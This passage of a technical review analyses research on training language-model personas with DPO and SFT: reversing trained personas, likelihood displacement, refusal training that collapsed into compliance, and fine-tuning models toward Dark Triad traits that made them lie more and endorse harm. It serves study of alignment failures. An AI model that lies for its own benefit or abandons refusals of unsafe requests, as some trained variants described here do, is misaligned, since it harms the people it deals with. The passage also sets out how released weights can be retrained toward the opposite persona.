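Full fine-tuning moves the endorsed and rejected statements further apart, which raises the persona's distinguishability. Im and Li reasoned that this should also make it easier to train the model toward the opposite persona. That persona has the same distinguishability because it uses the same statements with the labels swapped.

They tested this by reversing all the labels, so that for the "openness" persona, for example, Yes became the right answer to a statement of hatred for new ideas. They trained two copies of Llama-2-7B on the reversed labels, one from the base model and one that had already been trained with DPO on the correct labels. The second copy's loss fell significantly faster, both with average utilitarianism, which has low distinguishability, and with Buddhism, which has high distinguishability. Mistral-7B gave similar results for average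 utilitarianism and for willingness to make "acausal trades" with other AIs, which are deals between parties that can't communicate but can predict each other's choices.

The explanation fits the theory, but the loss doesn't reliably show which model reaches the opposite persona first. In DPO, the reference model is normally a copy of the model at the start of the run. If so here, both runs began with a loss of 0.693, even though the trained model was further from the opposite persona. A faster fall in loss then means that the trained model moved away from its own starting point faster. It might still have needed more steps than the base model to give the opposite answers.

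A test on Anthropic's dialogues about helpfulness and harmlessness comes closer to measuring this. Im and Li trained Llama-2-7B on the dialogues with LoRA adapters, then trained it again with the preferences reversed. They tracked the difference in log-probability between the preferred and rejected replies. Within the first 100 steps of reversed training, this difference had returned to near its level in the base model, so most of the effect of the original training was gone.

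This result matters to anyone who releases the weights of a model with a trained persona, because someone who wants the opposite persona can start from a model that already separates the statements well and needs only to reverse the labels. The effect may not be specific to the persona, since training on any set of Yes or No statements might help a model learn the next set faster. Comparing the trained model with one trained on an unrelated persona would distinguish this possibility from Im and Li's explanation.

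### Many personas at once

*Can DPO Learn Diverse Human Values?* is a revised version of the paper on generalization discussed earlier. It examines how learning changes as the number of personas grows. Im and Li model the embeddings of persona i as two round clouds of points, with centers at

b₀ + c_i for statements to endorse, and b₀ − c_i for statements to reject

Here b₀ is the shared part of the embeddings, and c_i is a unit vector in the persona's own direction, perpendicular to b₀ and to the other personas' directions. Within a cloud, each entry of an embedding is normally distributed around the center with standard deviation v.

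The two centers in this model are always 2 apart, so every persona has the same distinguishability, and the model can't explain why Buddhism is learned faster than utilitarianism. It isolates the effect of K, the number of personas. With K personas, only one statement in K concerns a given persona, and statements about the others contribute little because their directions are at right angles to that persona's direction. Im and Li prove that each training margin grows at a rate between β²/(8K) and 5β²/K, multiplied by the learning rate. Sixteen personas therefore need about 16 times as many steps as one persona to reach the same guaranteed margin.

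The proof covers a limited period of training, at the end of which every training margin lies between 0.027 and 1.10. With β = 0.1, a margin of 0.027 means that, for a statement the model should endorse, the ratio of its probability of Yes to that of No has risen by about a third. That counts as learned in the theory, but it changes the answer only if the model was nearly undecided. The upper figure is log 3, so this amount of training can't reverse the reference model's preference if it favors the wrong answer by more than 3^(1/β) to one. That limit is 3 to one for β = 1 and 59,049 to one for β = 0.1. Im and Li suggest that the limit helps explain why DPO often fails to reverse a reference model's preferences, and note that longer training would raise it.

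To test the effect of the number of personas, K, researchers drew 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 personas at random from the persona dataset. They trained on 90% of the statements for each persona and tested on the rest. After the same number of steps, the margins were smaller with more personas, for both training and held-out statements and for both last-layer and full training. The losses also fell more slowly, and the accuracies rose more slowly.

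The comparison at equal steps exaggerates how much mixing slows learning. An earlier version of the paper lists four GPUs with 32 statements each, so every step used 128 statements. One pass over a single persona's 900 training statements therefore takes about seven steps, while one pass over 16 personas takes about 113. In this theory, each step in the mixture contributes a sixteenth as much to learning a given persona, but a pass has 16 times as many steps, so the model should learn each persona about as well in one pass as it would if trained on that persona alone.

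The choice of personas may also affect the result. In the earlier version, the single persona was rule utilitarianism, and the pair was agreeableness and a desire for occasional freedom from human oversight. The set of 16 ranged from opposition to immigration to an interest in art. These sets differ in how easy their personas are to tell apart, as well as in size. Repeating the test with several randomly chosen sets of personas for each K would show how much of the slowdown comes from the number of personas alone.

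In the revision, Im and Li extend the evidence to three newer models, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B-Base, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B v0.3. All three are small open models with seven or eight billion parameters. For each model, they fitted a straight line that predicts the error on held-out statements from K, the number of personas. The line accounted for 99%, 97% and 95% of the variation, respectively. If the fits used the same five values of K, these percentages are less impressive than they look, because K = 16 lies far from the other values and largely determines the line.

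### What the error bound guarantees

In the paper's earlier version, the simplified bound on the error for new statements is about 227,000 for one persona with 500 statements on each side, far too high to guarantee anything. A more detailed formula in that version's appendix also depends on the spread of the clouds. With the values that Im and Li used to derive the simplified bound, it gives at best about 238,000, which is no more useful. The detailed bound shrinks much faster as the dataset grows, falling below 1 at about 13,000 statements on each side, compared with about 5.6 billion for the simplified bound.

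In the latest version, the bound for K personas with Q statements on each side is

error ≤ 2KQ² × e^(−Q/45)

For one persona and Q = 500, this comes to 7.5, which is far smaller than before but still above 1. Im and Li calculate that ten personas need more than 875 statements per cloud for an error near zero, meaning less than 0.05. The same formula gives about 764 for one persona and 1,009 for all 133 personas in the dataset. By this formula, the number of statements needed per persona grows only with the logarithm of the number of personas, which Im and Li call a scaling law, so adding personas would require only modestly more data for each one.

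But these numbers depend on conditions that the real data don't meet. One condition is that an embedding can have at most 5Q entries. Llama-3.1-8B's embeddings have 4,096 entries, so Q would have to be at least 820, but the dataset has only 500 statements on each side.

The latest bound is sharper, but it also assumes that the statements cluster more tightly. It requires v to be at most 1/(32√Q), where the earlier version allowed up to 1/(4√Q). Combined with the limit on the number of entries, this caps the average squared distance from the cloud's center at 0.005, down from 0.31. In the earlier version, Im and Li scaled the real personas' embeddings to an average length of 1 and measured this average at 0.227, which is within the old limit but far above the new one.

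The shared part of the embeddings, b₀, causes a similar problem. The theorem limits its length to at most one half, compared with 1 for the persona's own direction, so two statements from different personas would have a cosine similarity of at most about 0.2. The high average similarity that Im and Li measured suggests that the real shared part is longer than that.

Finally, the bound holds only with a certain probability, which the theorem puts at no less than

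1 − 8KQ^(9/4) × e^(−min(c√Q/5, Q^(3/4)/256))

where c is a constant that the paper doesn't specify. For one persona and Q = 500, the amount subtracted from 1 is more than six million, whatever the value of c. It can't fall below 1 until Q reaches about 143,000. So even with the 875 statements that Im and Li suggest for ten personas, the theorem wouldn't guarantee a low error. A developer choosing the size of a dataset would learn more by training on part of the statements and checking each persona's held-out answers as the number rises.

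## When does the training raise the probability of the wrong answer?

Preference training can make the preferred answer less likely even as the loss falls and the reward margin grows. This is called likelihood displacement, and it is harmful when the lost probability moves to an answer with a different meaning. The risk is greatest when the preferred and rejected answers mean nearly the same thing, as No and Never do. Persona statements usually pair Yes with No, which is safer, but the model may still become less likely to give the exact word it was trained to give.

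### A falling loss with a falling answer

The DPO loss depends only on the ratio between the probabilities of two answers. Suppose a model can give three answers to a statement, and DPO with β = 0.1 is meant to train it to prefer No to Never. The table shows two possible outcomes.

| | No (preferred) | Never (rejected) | Yes | Reward margin | DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.693 |
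| Outcome A | 0.90 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.271 | 0.567 |
| Outcome B | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.69 | 0.271 | 0.567 |

In both outcomes No is 30 times as likely as Never, so the loss is the same, even though the model usually answers Yes in outcome B. The SFT loss depends only on the probability of No, so it would fall from 0.511 to 0.105 in outcome A and rise to 1.204 in outcome B.

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment* and produced it by training on a single persona statement. They first ran one pass of SFT over all 1,000 of the persona dataset's statements on whether the end justifies the means. The target answers were drawn at random from words such as No, Never and Maybe for statements that fit the trait, and Yes, Sure and Certainly for the others. They then trained on one statement alone for 100 steps of DPO, with β = 0.1 and one-token answers.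 They did ten runs for each model and pair of words, and discarded any run in which the loss rose at some step.

| Model | Preferred over rejected | Largest fall of the preferred answer | Gains with the same meaning | Gains with a different meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 to 0.27 | other forms of "yes" | none |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | "No" after a space | Yes and other forms of it |
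| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.77 | other forms of "yes" | none |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | other forms of "no" | "yes", "Yeah" |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.03 | other forms of "yes" | none |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | other forms of "sure" | "Maybe", "No", "Never" |

The largest fall in the table is harmless because the meaning of the answer didn't change. Llama-3-8B treats "Yes", "yes" and "yes" after a space as separate tokens. Its probability of "Yes" rose at first and then fell sharply, but by step 100 the two lower-case forms had together gained 0.95 in probability.

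When OLMo-1B learned to prefer No to Never, some probability briefly moved to the opposite answer, Yes. After five steps, the probability of Yes had risen by 0.40 on average, and Yes was among the three tokens with the largest gains in all eight runs that Razin and colleagues kept. By step 25, "no" with a leading space had gained 0.90. On the other two models, words with a different meaning made the top three in only a few runs, and by step 100 they had dropped out of it on all three models. The table gives the largest fall between any two steps, so OLMo-1B's fall from 0.85 to 0.01 probably reflects the later move to another form of "no" more than the early rise of Yes.

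An early reversal still matters because one pass over a single persona's statements may take only about seven steps. Step counts aren't directly comparable between experiments with different learning rates, but a developer who checks only the loss wouldn't know which phase the model had reached.

Skipping the SFT pass removed the reversal on OLMo-1B but made it more common on Gemma-2B, where Yes was among the top gainers in seven of ten runs at step 5. The squared loss that Azar and colleagues proposed to restrain DPO didn't prevent the reversal either. With that loss on OLMo-1B, Yes had gained 0.50 by step 25, in all ten runs.

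### Why a third answer gains

Razin and colleagues prove that if only the output rows train, training on a single statement never lowers the preferred answer's probability, so it can't cause displacement. This counts against Ren and Sutherland's explanation that displacement comes from a "squeezing effect", in which pushing one answer down mostly raises the probability of answers that are already likely. When the embedding is fixed, the upward push on the preferred answer always offsets this effect.

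Displacement therefore depends on changes to the embedding. A DPO step moves the statement's embedding in the direction w_No − w_Never, the difference between the two output rows. The effect on the score of any other token z is proportional to

w_z · (w_No − w_Never)

Suppose each row had only two numbers, and the first measured how negative the word is. Let No be (3, 1), Never (4, −1) and Yes (−3, 1). Subtracting Never from No gives (−1, 2), and the dot product of this difference with each row is −1 for No, −6 for Never and +5 for Yes. Yes scores highest because Never is more negative than No, so moving from Never toward No also moves partly toward Yes.

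With the starting probabilities from the first table, moving the embedding by a tenth of that difference raises the probability of No from 0.60 to 0.62, because the probability of Never falls so much. Moving it by half the difference lowers No to 0.23 and raises Yes to 0.76. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) shows a similar pattern during training, in which the preferred answer's log-probability rises slowly and then declines, while the rejected answer's falls throughout.

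For Yes over No, the difference is (−6, 0), so Yes gains 18 and No loses 18. Another form of "yes" with the row (−4, 1) would gain 24, more than Yes itself, so a model can drift to a different spelling. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) reports a related effect in longer answers, where one training step also raised the probability of paraphrases of the preferred answer. The paper suggests this "semantic spillover" as a possible cause of displacement.

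These sums leave out the output rows, which change at the same time and always in favor of the preferred answer. Displacement occurs only when the embedding's effect is stronger. Razin and colleagues split the difference between the two rows into a part along the preferred answer's row and a part at right angles to it. The right-angle part, which can favor unrelated words, was larger for all six pairs in their table. It dominated most for No over Never on Gemma-2B, at 3.14 against 0.16, yet that pair had the smallest fall of the six. The split therefore helps explain how displacement can happen but doesn't predict its size.

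Other statements in the training data can add to the problem, even if they use different answer words. Razin and colleagues show that training a model to prefer Sure over Never on one statement tends to lower the probability of Yes on another if the model is more likely to answer Sure than Never to that second statement.

### Finding risky pairs of longer answers

For answers of several tokens, Razin and colleagues derive a measure of similarity called the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score:

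CHES = S⁺ · S⁻ − ‖S⁺‖²

S⁺ is the sum of the embeddings from which the model predicts each token of the preferred answer, and S⁻ is the same sum for the rejected answer. A higher score means the answers are more alike and the risk is greater. If S⁺ is (3, 1), a rejected answer with S⁻ = (3, 2) scores 11 − 10 = 1, and one with S⁻ = (1, −3) scores 0 − 10 = −10.

The score doesn't help with one-word answers, because both sums then contain only the prompt's embedding and every item scores 0. It becomes useful when a developer trains a persona on sentences or essays.

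To test it, Razin and colleagues ranked the pairs in two collections of ordinary preference data, UltraFeedback and AlpacaFarm, by score and trained models on groups of 512 pairs from different points in the ranking. The preferred answers fell more in probability in groups with higher scores, and rose in the lowest-scoring groups. Counting the edits that turn one answer into the other didn't predict displacement, and neither did comparing the embeddings at the ends of the two answers.

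### When refusals turn into compliance

Razin and colleagues found a more serious case when they trained two chat models to refuse unsafe requests from SORRY-Bench. Each model wrote two answers to every request, and a judge model labeled each answer as a refusal or not. Refusals counted as preferred, and if both answers were of the same type, a reward model ranked them. The models already refused most requests, so both answers were refusals for more than 70% of the prompts, much like preferring "No" over "Never".

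After one pass of DPO, the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT. Rates on held-out prompts fell by similar amounts. The training aimed only at refusal, so a trade-off with helpfulness can't explain the drop.

Two changes prevented the drop. One was to keep only the 5% of pairs (about 18 of 370) with the lowest CHES scores, adjusted for length because a long rejected answer tends to raise the score. The other was to add an SFT term, which rewards the model directly for the preferred refusal. Filtering raised refusal rates more than the SFT term did, but it stopped helping when Razin and colleagues kept more than 15% of the pairs.

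Filtering didn't stop the displacement. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the average log-probability of the preferred refusals fell by 48.1 with plain DPO and by 27.7 with filtering, while it rose by 28.6 with the SFT term. The filtered model refused more often even though the preferred refusals had become less likely, so much of the lost probability must have gone to other refusals. A fall in the preferred answer's probability is therefore a warning, and a developer has to check the model's outputs to know whether the fall did harm.

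### Later remedies

Several later methods change the loss so that it no longer treats outcomes A and B as equal. *DPO-Shift* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) multiplies the rejected answer's term by a factor below 1. With a factor of 0.9, outcome A would have a margin of 0.248 and outcome B a margin of 0.237, so the loss would be slightly lower for A. On Llama-3-8B, this method made preferred answers more likely than DPO did, but a slightly smaller share of test pairs had a positive margin. Both effects grow as the factor gets smaller.

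In *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) let β vary for each answer. In their method, SquaredPO, β doubles when an answer's probability halves. In outcome B, the β for Never would have grown thirtyfold and the loss would be close to zero, so the updates would have become tiny before the model reached that outcome.

In a comparison on summaries of Reddit posts, 99.63% of the preferred summaries that became less likely during the first pass of DPO training kept losing probability in each of the next three passes, compared with 4.21% under SquaredPO. After four passes, GPT-4 preferred the SquaredPO model's summaries to the untrained model's 51.0% of the time, compared with 34.7% for DPO. SquaredPO avoided most of the damage from long training but didn't improve much on the original model. After a single pass, DPO was slightly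 ahead, at 51.8% to SquaredPO's 50.8%, and preferred summaries still lost some probability under both methods.

CHES filtering discards similar pairs, so the model can't learn anything from them. Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, keep these pairs. They train with DPO on pairs whose ratings are far apart, then with SFT on the preferred answer from pairs whose ratings are close. They report better results than DPO on three benchmarks judged by language models. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) also argues that similar pairs may hold useful information, even if a loss based on the margin can't use it well. It still calls displacement a "critical issue" for DPO and its variants.

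An SFT term keeps the preferred answer likely, but it may not protect the model's other abilities. In *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, Yuan (2026) trained a four-billion-parameter model on questions about financial filings, using a form of DPO with an SFT term. The preferred answers stayed about as likely as before, and more than 96% of the margin came from making the rejected ones less likely. Accuracy at extracting facts barely changed, but accuracy at sorting questions into five categories, which the preference data didn't cover, fell by 30 points. Yuan didn't run the same training without the SFT term, so it's unclear whether the term reduced this damage or added to it.

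### Choosing and checking answer words

For persona statements, the simplest protection is to use the same two answer words throughout the data and to choose words with clearly opposite meanings, such as Yes and No. Graded questionnaires are riskier because a pair that prefers "strongly agree" to "agree" contains two similar answers, like a pair that prefers No to Never. A developer who wants strong agreement could pair "strongly agree" with "strongly disagree", or use SFT, where a lower loss on an item always means the target answer is more likely.

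A developer can also look for likely side effects before training by taking the dot product of each token's output row with the difference between the two answers' rows. This takes little computation, and the tokens with the highest results are the ones to monitor.

During training, the margin needs to be read alongside the absolute probability of the preferred answer. For Yes and No items, it helps to record separate probability totals for all forms of "yes", all forms of "no", and everything else at several points in the run. Llama-3-8B's fall from 0.99 to 0.03 would hardly show in the "yes" total, while OLMo-1B's early turn toward Yes would show there at once.

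## Does a trait trained on questionnaire items show up on new questions?

Training a model on a few dozen questionnaire answers can change how it answers other questionnaires, moral dilemmas and questions about lying. The effect is usually largest on questions that resemble the training items, and the training often also changes traits that it did not cover. The main evidence comes from Lulla and colleagues, who trained models on three antisocial traits, and from several studies that used surveys of human values.

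### Training on the Dark Triad

In psychology, the Dark Triad is Machiavellianism (a manipulative attitude to other people), narcissism (excessive self-love) and psychopathy (a lack of empathy). Lulla and colleagues trained seven models on these traits: GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini from OpenAI, Gemini 2.0 Flash and 2.5 Flash from Google, and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B.

Lulla and colleagues took their data from four published questionnaires. The 36 Machiavellianism items combine the 20 items of the MACH-IV, from 1970, with 16 from a newer scale. They made one training set for each of three traits and a fourth that combines all three, with about 140 items. Each example paired a question about how the model would respond to a statement with a target answer such as "I would answer that I strongly agree with that statement". They trained with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), without preference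 pairs.

Each set produced a "dark" variant of every model, trained on the answers that score highest on the trait, and a "light" variant, trained on the opposite answers. This gave eight variants of each of the seven models, or 56 trained models in all. The trained and untrained models each took the same tests five times. The tests were two new questionnaires, 20 moral dilemmas and six choices between lying and telling the truth, and 318 people had taken them in an earlier part of the study.

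The training examples also included a system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the question, which described the model as trained to simulate personality profiles and instructed it to "emulate behavioral patterns associated with specific traits". Lulla and colleagues conclude that the models generalized from narrow data to a broader persona, but the prompt had already instructed them to treat the answers as signs of a personality. Training without the prompt would show how much of the change comes from the items alone. If the prompt also preceded the test questions, part of the change could be the models role-playing as instructed.

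### A second questionnaire for the same traits

The Short Dark Triad has 27 statements, nine for each trait, which the respondent rates from 1 to 5. The table gives the average scores across the seven models.

| Trained on | Machiavellianism | Narcissism | Psychopathy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.73 | 2.65 | 2.16 |
| Machiavellianism | 4.22 | 3.60 | 3.86 |
| Narcissism | 3.81 | 3.69 | 3.36 |
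| Psychopathy | 3.96 | 3.44 | 3.58 |
| All three | 3.99 | 3.76 | 3.57 |

*Evaluating Psychological Safety of Large Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2022) reports human averages of 2.96, 2.97 and 2.09, based on ten studies with 7,863 participants. The untrained models scored close to these averages or below them, and all the dark variants scored well above them.

No statement appears in both the training data and the test, but some test statements closely paraphrase training statements. The narcissism training set includes "It makes me uncomfortable to be the center of attention", and the test includes "I hate being the center of attention". Both also have a statement about feeling embarrassed by compliments. Lulla and colleagues take the lack of identical statements as proof that the models had not simply memorized answers, but for these items the test measures little more than whether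 the model recognizes a reworded question.

The largest change in the table is a rise of 1.70 points in psychopathy after training on Machiavellianism. Paraphrases can't explain it, because the Machiavellianism items are about flattery, lying, trust and power, while much of the psychopathy scale is about revenge, danger, casual sex and trouble with the law. Here the training changed answers on subjects it hadn't covered, though the results varied considerably around these averages. For example, the models trained on psychopathy had a standard deviation of 1.27 points on the psychopathy scale.

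### One dark persona or three traits?

Every dark variant scored highest on Machiavellianism, whatever trait it was trained on. This is partly because the untrained models already scored highest on that scale. *Evaluating Large Language Models with Psychometrics* (2024) also found that untrained models typically score higher on Machiavellianism and narcissism than on psychopathy.

The wording of the test may also contribute. In the items Li and colleagues print, agreeing with any of the nine Machiavellianism statements raises the score, while agreeing with three of the narcissism statements or two of the psychopathy statements lowers it. A model that strongly agreed with everything would score 5.00 on Machiavellianism, 4.11 on psychopathy and 3.67 on narcissism. Lulla and colleagues balanced their training answers to discourage a habit of agreeing. The light variants, whose data were equally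 balanced, scored below the untrained models on all three scales, so this habit can't be the main explanation for the dark variants' scores. But it could still have raised their Machiavellianism scores more than the other two.

The gains over the untrained models' scores are more informative than the ranking. The average gain across the three single-trait variants and three scales was 1.21 points. Some of the variation arose because one training set had a stronger effect overall or one scale was easier to move. After subtracting both effects, a variant's gain on its own trait was only 0.05 points more than expected for Machiavellianism, 0.22 for narcissism and 0.04 for psychopathy. Training on Machiavellianism produced a higher psychopathy score than training on psychopathy did.

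The models therefore learned mostly a general antisocial persona, with a small part specific to narcissism. Lulla and colleagues note a similar pattern in people, whose scores for Machiavellianism and psychopathy are more closely related to each other than to narcissism. They also connect the result to emergent misalignment, which a later section covers. A simpler explanation for at least part of the overlap is that a model trained only on narcissism items has no training examples to keep its answers about revenge or manipulation from changing. A developer who wants one of these traits without the others would probably have to include items for the other traits, with the model's original answers as targets.

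### Scores for empathy

The Affective and Cognitive Measure of Empathy has 36 statements on three scales. Cognitive empathy is recognizing what others feel, and affective resonance is sharing those feelings. Affective dissonance is feeling the opposite, such as amusement at someone's humiliation.

The last scale is easy to misread because a high score means little dissonance. *Individual differences in the empathic experience of pain*, which gave people the same questionnaire, reverse-scores these items so that a higher score means more empathy. According to *Disentangling Counter‐Empathy*, five of the items are about pleasure in others' misfortune and another five seem to measure everyday sadism.

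Lulla and colleagues found that the average on this scale fell from 4.64 for the untrained models to 3.17 after training on narcissism, 2.89 after psychopathy and 2.39 after Machiavellianism. The scale is reverse-scored, so the fall means that the models agreed more with cruel statements. Before reversal, average agreement rose from 1.36 to 3.61 on the five-point scale after training on Machiavellianism. Affective resonance also fell.

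Cognitive empathy was almost unchanged after training on Machiavellianism (3.63, compared with 3.62 for the untrained models) and rose to 4.16 after training on narcissism. The trained models' answers described someone who reads other people well but doesn't care how they feel, which is how psychologists often describe people with these traits. The models had therefore not learned to give the least kind answer to every question.

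Lulla and colleagues say that these results mirror their human data, but the human evidence is weaker than they suggest. They call affective dissonance the most central link between the three traits in people. In their replication of an earlier network analysis, however, it came third with a centrality of 1.00, behind affective resonance at 1.21 and psychopathy at 1.07. A separate regression supports their claim better, because affective dissonance was the strongest or joint strongest predictor of each trait. But for narcissism, that regression predicted the scores of people left out of the fit less accurately than guessing the average would have.

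### Moral dilemmas and lies

Moral dilemmas are further from the training data because they describe situations and ask whether to act. Lulla and colleagues used ten "incongruent" dilemmas, in which harming someone produces a better overall outcome, and ten "congruent" ones, in which the harm isn't worth it. Injuring one person to save five lives would be incongruent, while injuring one person to save five bicycles would be congruent. Utilitarians, who judge acts by their overall consequences, would injure the person to save the lives but not the bicycles. Deontologists, who hold that some acts are wrong whatever their consequences, would refuse in both cases.

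The psychologists Conway and Gawronski designed this pairing to separate the two ways of thinking. They assume that a person answers as a utilitarian with probability U. Otherwise, the person follows a rule against harm with probability D, and accepts the harm if neither applies. Two formulas recover these probabilities from the answers:

U = share of harms rejected in congruent dilemmas − share rejected in incongruent dilemmas

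D = share rejected in incongruent dilemmas / (1 − U)

The table shows how often the models endorsed harm, along with U and D as calculated from those averages.

| Trained on | Harm endorsed, congruent | Harm endorsed, incongruent | U | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 22.3% | 49.6% | 0.27 | 0.69 |
| Machiavellianism | 54.0% | 71.2% | 0.17 | 0.35 |
| Narcissism | 40.3% | 67.5% | 0.27 | 0.45 |
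| Psychopathy | 50.2% | 70.6% | 0.20 | 0.37 |
| All three | 44.3% | 71.9% | 0.28 | 0.39 |

After training on Machiavellianism, the calculation shows a much weaker rule against harm, while the utilitarian part stayed about the same or fell in every variant. Lulla and colleagues describe these models as morally flexible, but the models do not appear to weigh costs and benefits more than before. They endorsed more than half of the harms that neither theory would justify. A habit of answering yes would produce a similar pattern, because answering yes endorses the harm in every dilemma.

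The deception test had three scenarios where lying would benefit the model at another player's expense. Untrained models lied in an average of 1.03 scenarios. That average rose to 1.62 after training on narcissism, 1.53 after psychopathy and 1.43 after Machiavellianism. In three other scenarios, telling the truth helped the other player with little or no disadvantage. The average number of honest answers fell from 2.41 to 1.81 after training on narcissism, but only to 2.31 after training on all three traits.

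The type of training explained less of the variation in scores as the tests became less like the training data. It accounted for 52% to 68% of the variance on the Short Dark Triad, 39% to 52% on the two kinds of dilemma and 32% for selfish lies, but only 5% for helpful honesty. Lulla and colleagues report that nearly all of these effects are highly significant, but they count each of the hundreds of runs as a separate observation. The runs come from only seven models made by three companies, and repeated runs of the same model are not independent evidence, so the sample is effectively much smaller than the number of runs.

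All of these outcomes were also ratings or choices between two options. The training had made the models too prone to short, fixed answers to be of much general use, which Lulla and colleagues list among the study's limitations. A later section takes up the separate question of whether such models would behave antisocially in a longer task.

### Training in the other direction

The light variants averaged 1.89 on the whole Short Dark Triad. Lulla and colleagues compare this with 2.73 for the untrained models, but they give the same figure for Machiavellianism alone. The untrained models' average across the three scales is 2.51, so the light variants fell by about 0.62 points, while the dark ones rose by 1.22. The untrained models started nearer the bottom of the scale, so the difference is smaller when each change is measured against the room available. Light training covered 41% of the distance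 to the lowest possible score, and dark training covered 49% of the distance to the highest.

Li and colleagues had already lowered these scores with preference pairs, in an experiment added to a later version of their 2022 paper. They started with several models' answers to the Big Five Inventory, a questionnaire on five broad traits such as agreeableness and neuroticism. They kept 4,318 answers from results that were more agreeable and less neurotic than the human average. GPT-3.5 then wrote an opposing answer to each, with a reason, as the rejected response in the pair.

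After DPO on these pairs, the chat version of Llama-2-7B scored lower on all three parts of the Short Dark Triad. Machiavellianism fell from 3.31 to 2.16, narcissism from 3.36 to 2.52 and psychopathy from 2.69 to 1.93. The Big Five Inventory isn't designed to measure these traits, so this is broader generalization than from one Dark Triad questionnaire to another. However, Machiavellianism fell most, and a habit of disagreeing would also lower that score most. Li and colleagues tested the trained model only on the Short Dark Triad, so the study doesn't show whether its responses to dilemmas or other choices also changed.

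### From value surveys to opinions

Other researchers have trained models on human values instead of antisocial traits. Most use the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of ten basic values, which include security, achievement, tradition and benevolence. The theory arranges them in a circle, with compatible values next to each other and conflicting ones on opposite sides.

Kang, Park and colleagues (2023), in *From Values to Opinions*, trained LLaMA-7B to match the values of particular groups. They used value scores from 54,763 respondents to the European Social Survey to form 128 target profiles, one for each of 28 countries and 100 clusters of similar people. The training data were arguments on public issues, labeled with the values they express. In one task, the model learned to write "I would say" or "I would not say" before an argument, depending on whether the group held the values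 expressed in the argument. In the other, it learned to rate how much an argument was "like me" on a six-point scale.

They compared the trained models with the original LLaMA, which received the same target profile and definitions of the values in its prompt. They measured squared error after rescaling all scores to 0–1.

| Test | Prompt only | Trained | Reduction in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A standard value questionnaire | 0.189 | 0.034 | 82% |
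| Opinions on social and political questions | 0.137 | 0.099 | 28% |
| Everyday behavior scenarios | 0.073 | 0.071 | 3% |

Training had a large advantage on a questionnaire with the same six-point scale but almost none on everyday scenarios, where the improvement was statistically significant for only two of the ten values. The scenario test checked whether, for example, a model with a higher target score for achievement agreed with more achievement-related actions. It used no record of what people had done. The opinion test is better evidence because it compared the models' answers with those of real survey respondents. But on questions about democracy, training did worse than prompting, with an error of 0.140 compared with 0.072.

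*RobotValues* (2026) also found a smaller gain on questions less like the training data. It trained a small model on household situations in which a robot must choose between values, with the prompt naming the value to put first. Accuracy rose from 32% to 78% on this task, but only from 48% to 54% on a separate test of everyday questions and answers. The model had learned to follow instructions about values, which is different from holding a value when the prompt doesn't mention it.

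### Moral judgments after training on ratings

Nie, Mai and colleagues (2025) tested questionnaire training more directly in *From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift*. They wrote 594 statements of the ten values and used paraphrased instructions to turn them into 16,000 requests for a rating from 1 to 6. To weaken a value, they set the target rating to 1 for all its statements and kept the untrained model's ratings for statements of the other nine values. They trained Falcon3-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B this way with SFT, once for each value. Unlike Lulla and colleagues, they also trained a control model on the same prompts with no ratings changed, to remove the effect of learning the format.

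On held-out statements, ratings for the target value fell by an average of 2.3 to 2.6 points, depending on the model, while ratings for the other values changed by only 0.2 to 0.6 points. This training was much more selective than the Dark Triad training, in which the other traits often rose as much as the target. The antisocial traits may be more closely related, but including unchanged ratings in the training data probably helped. Without them, neighboring values would probably move together. The activation steering in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026) benefits from this tendency when it can apply only a few vectors.

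Nie and colleagues then tested the models on posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. In one example, a person who has just got out of debt refuses to lend money to a friend in need. Someone who values security highly should side with the poster, and someone who doesn't should side with the friend. GPT-4o labeled each post with a value and the expected verdicts. Two people rated how reasonable 290 of the labels were, and the average was more than 4 out of 5.

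The score is the rise in probability of the verdict expected from someone with little commitment to the value, minus the rise in probability of the opposite verdict. Any other verdict counts half. Moving five percentage points of probability from the opposite verdict to the expected one therefore gives a score of 10. The table shows the results for values with enough posts.

| Value weakened | Falcon3-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
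|---|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | 12.5 | 25.6 | 8.7 |
| Achievement | 13.7 | 19.2 | 39.6 |
| Power | −0.9 | 7.4 | 5.4 |
| Security | 10.6 | 12.4 | 60.7 |
| Conformity | −3.6 | −2.4 | −3.0 |
| Benevolence | 3.5 | 9.0 | 14.0 |
| Universalism | 3.6 | 8.2 | 14.6 |

Most values had the expected effect on moral judgments about Reddit disputes, although the training data contained nothing similar. The averages, weighted by the number of posts, were 5.1, 10.6 and 18.5. Qwen3's lead depends heavily on one value, security. Without it, Qwen3's average would be 9.5.

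Good scores on held-out questionnaire items don't guarantee an effect elsewhere. Conformity training clearly worked on the questionnaire, but in all three models the effect failed to carry over to questions outside it. Qwen3's ratings for held-out conformity statements fell by 3.1 points, more than for most other values.

Nie and colleagues suspected that the wording of the statements was affecting the scores. About three quarters of the conformity statements contained words of restraint, such as "obey", "adhere" or "rules", and only a fifth contained words of action, such as "choose" or "support". When GPT-4o rewrote the conformity statements in more active terms, the conformity scores rose to between 2.0 and 3.6. Rewriting the statements for self-direction, benevolence and universalism in terms of restraint lowered their scores. Qwen3's universalism score dropped from 14.6 to −11.8.

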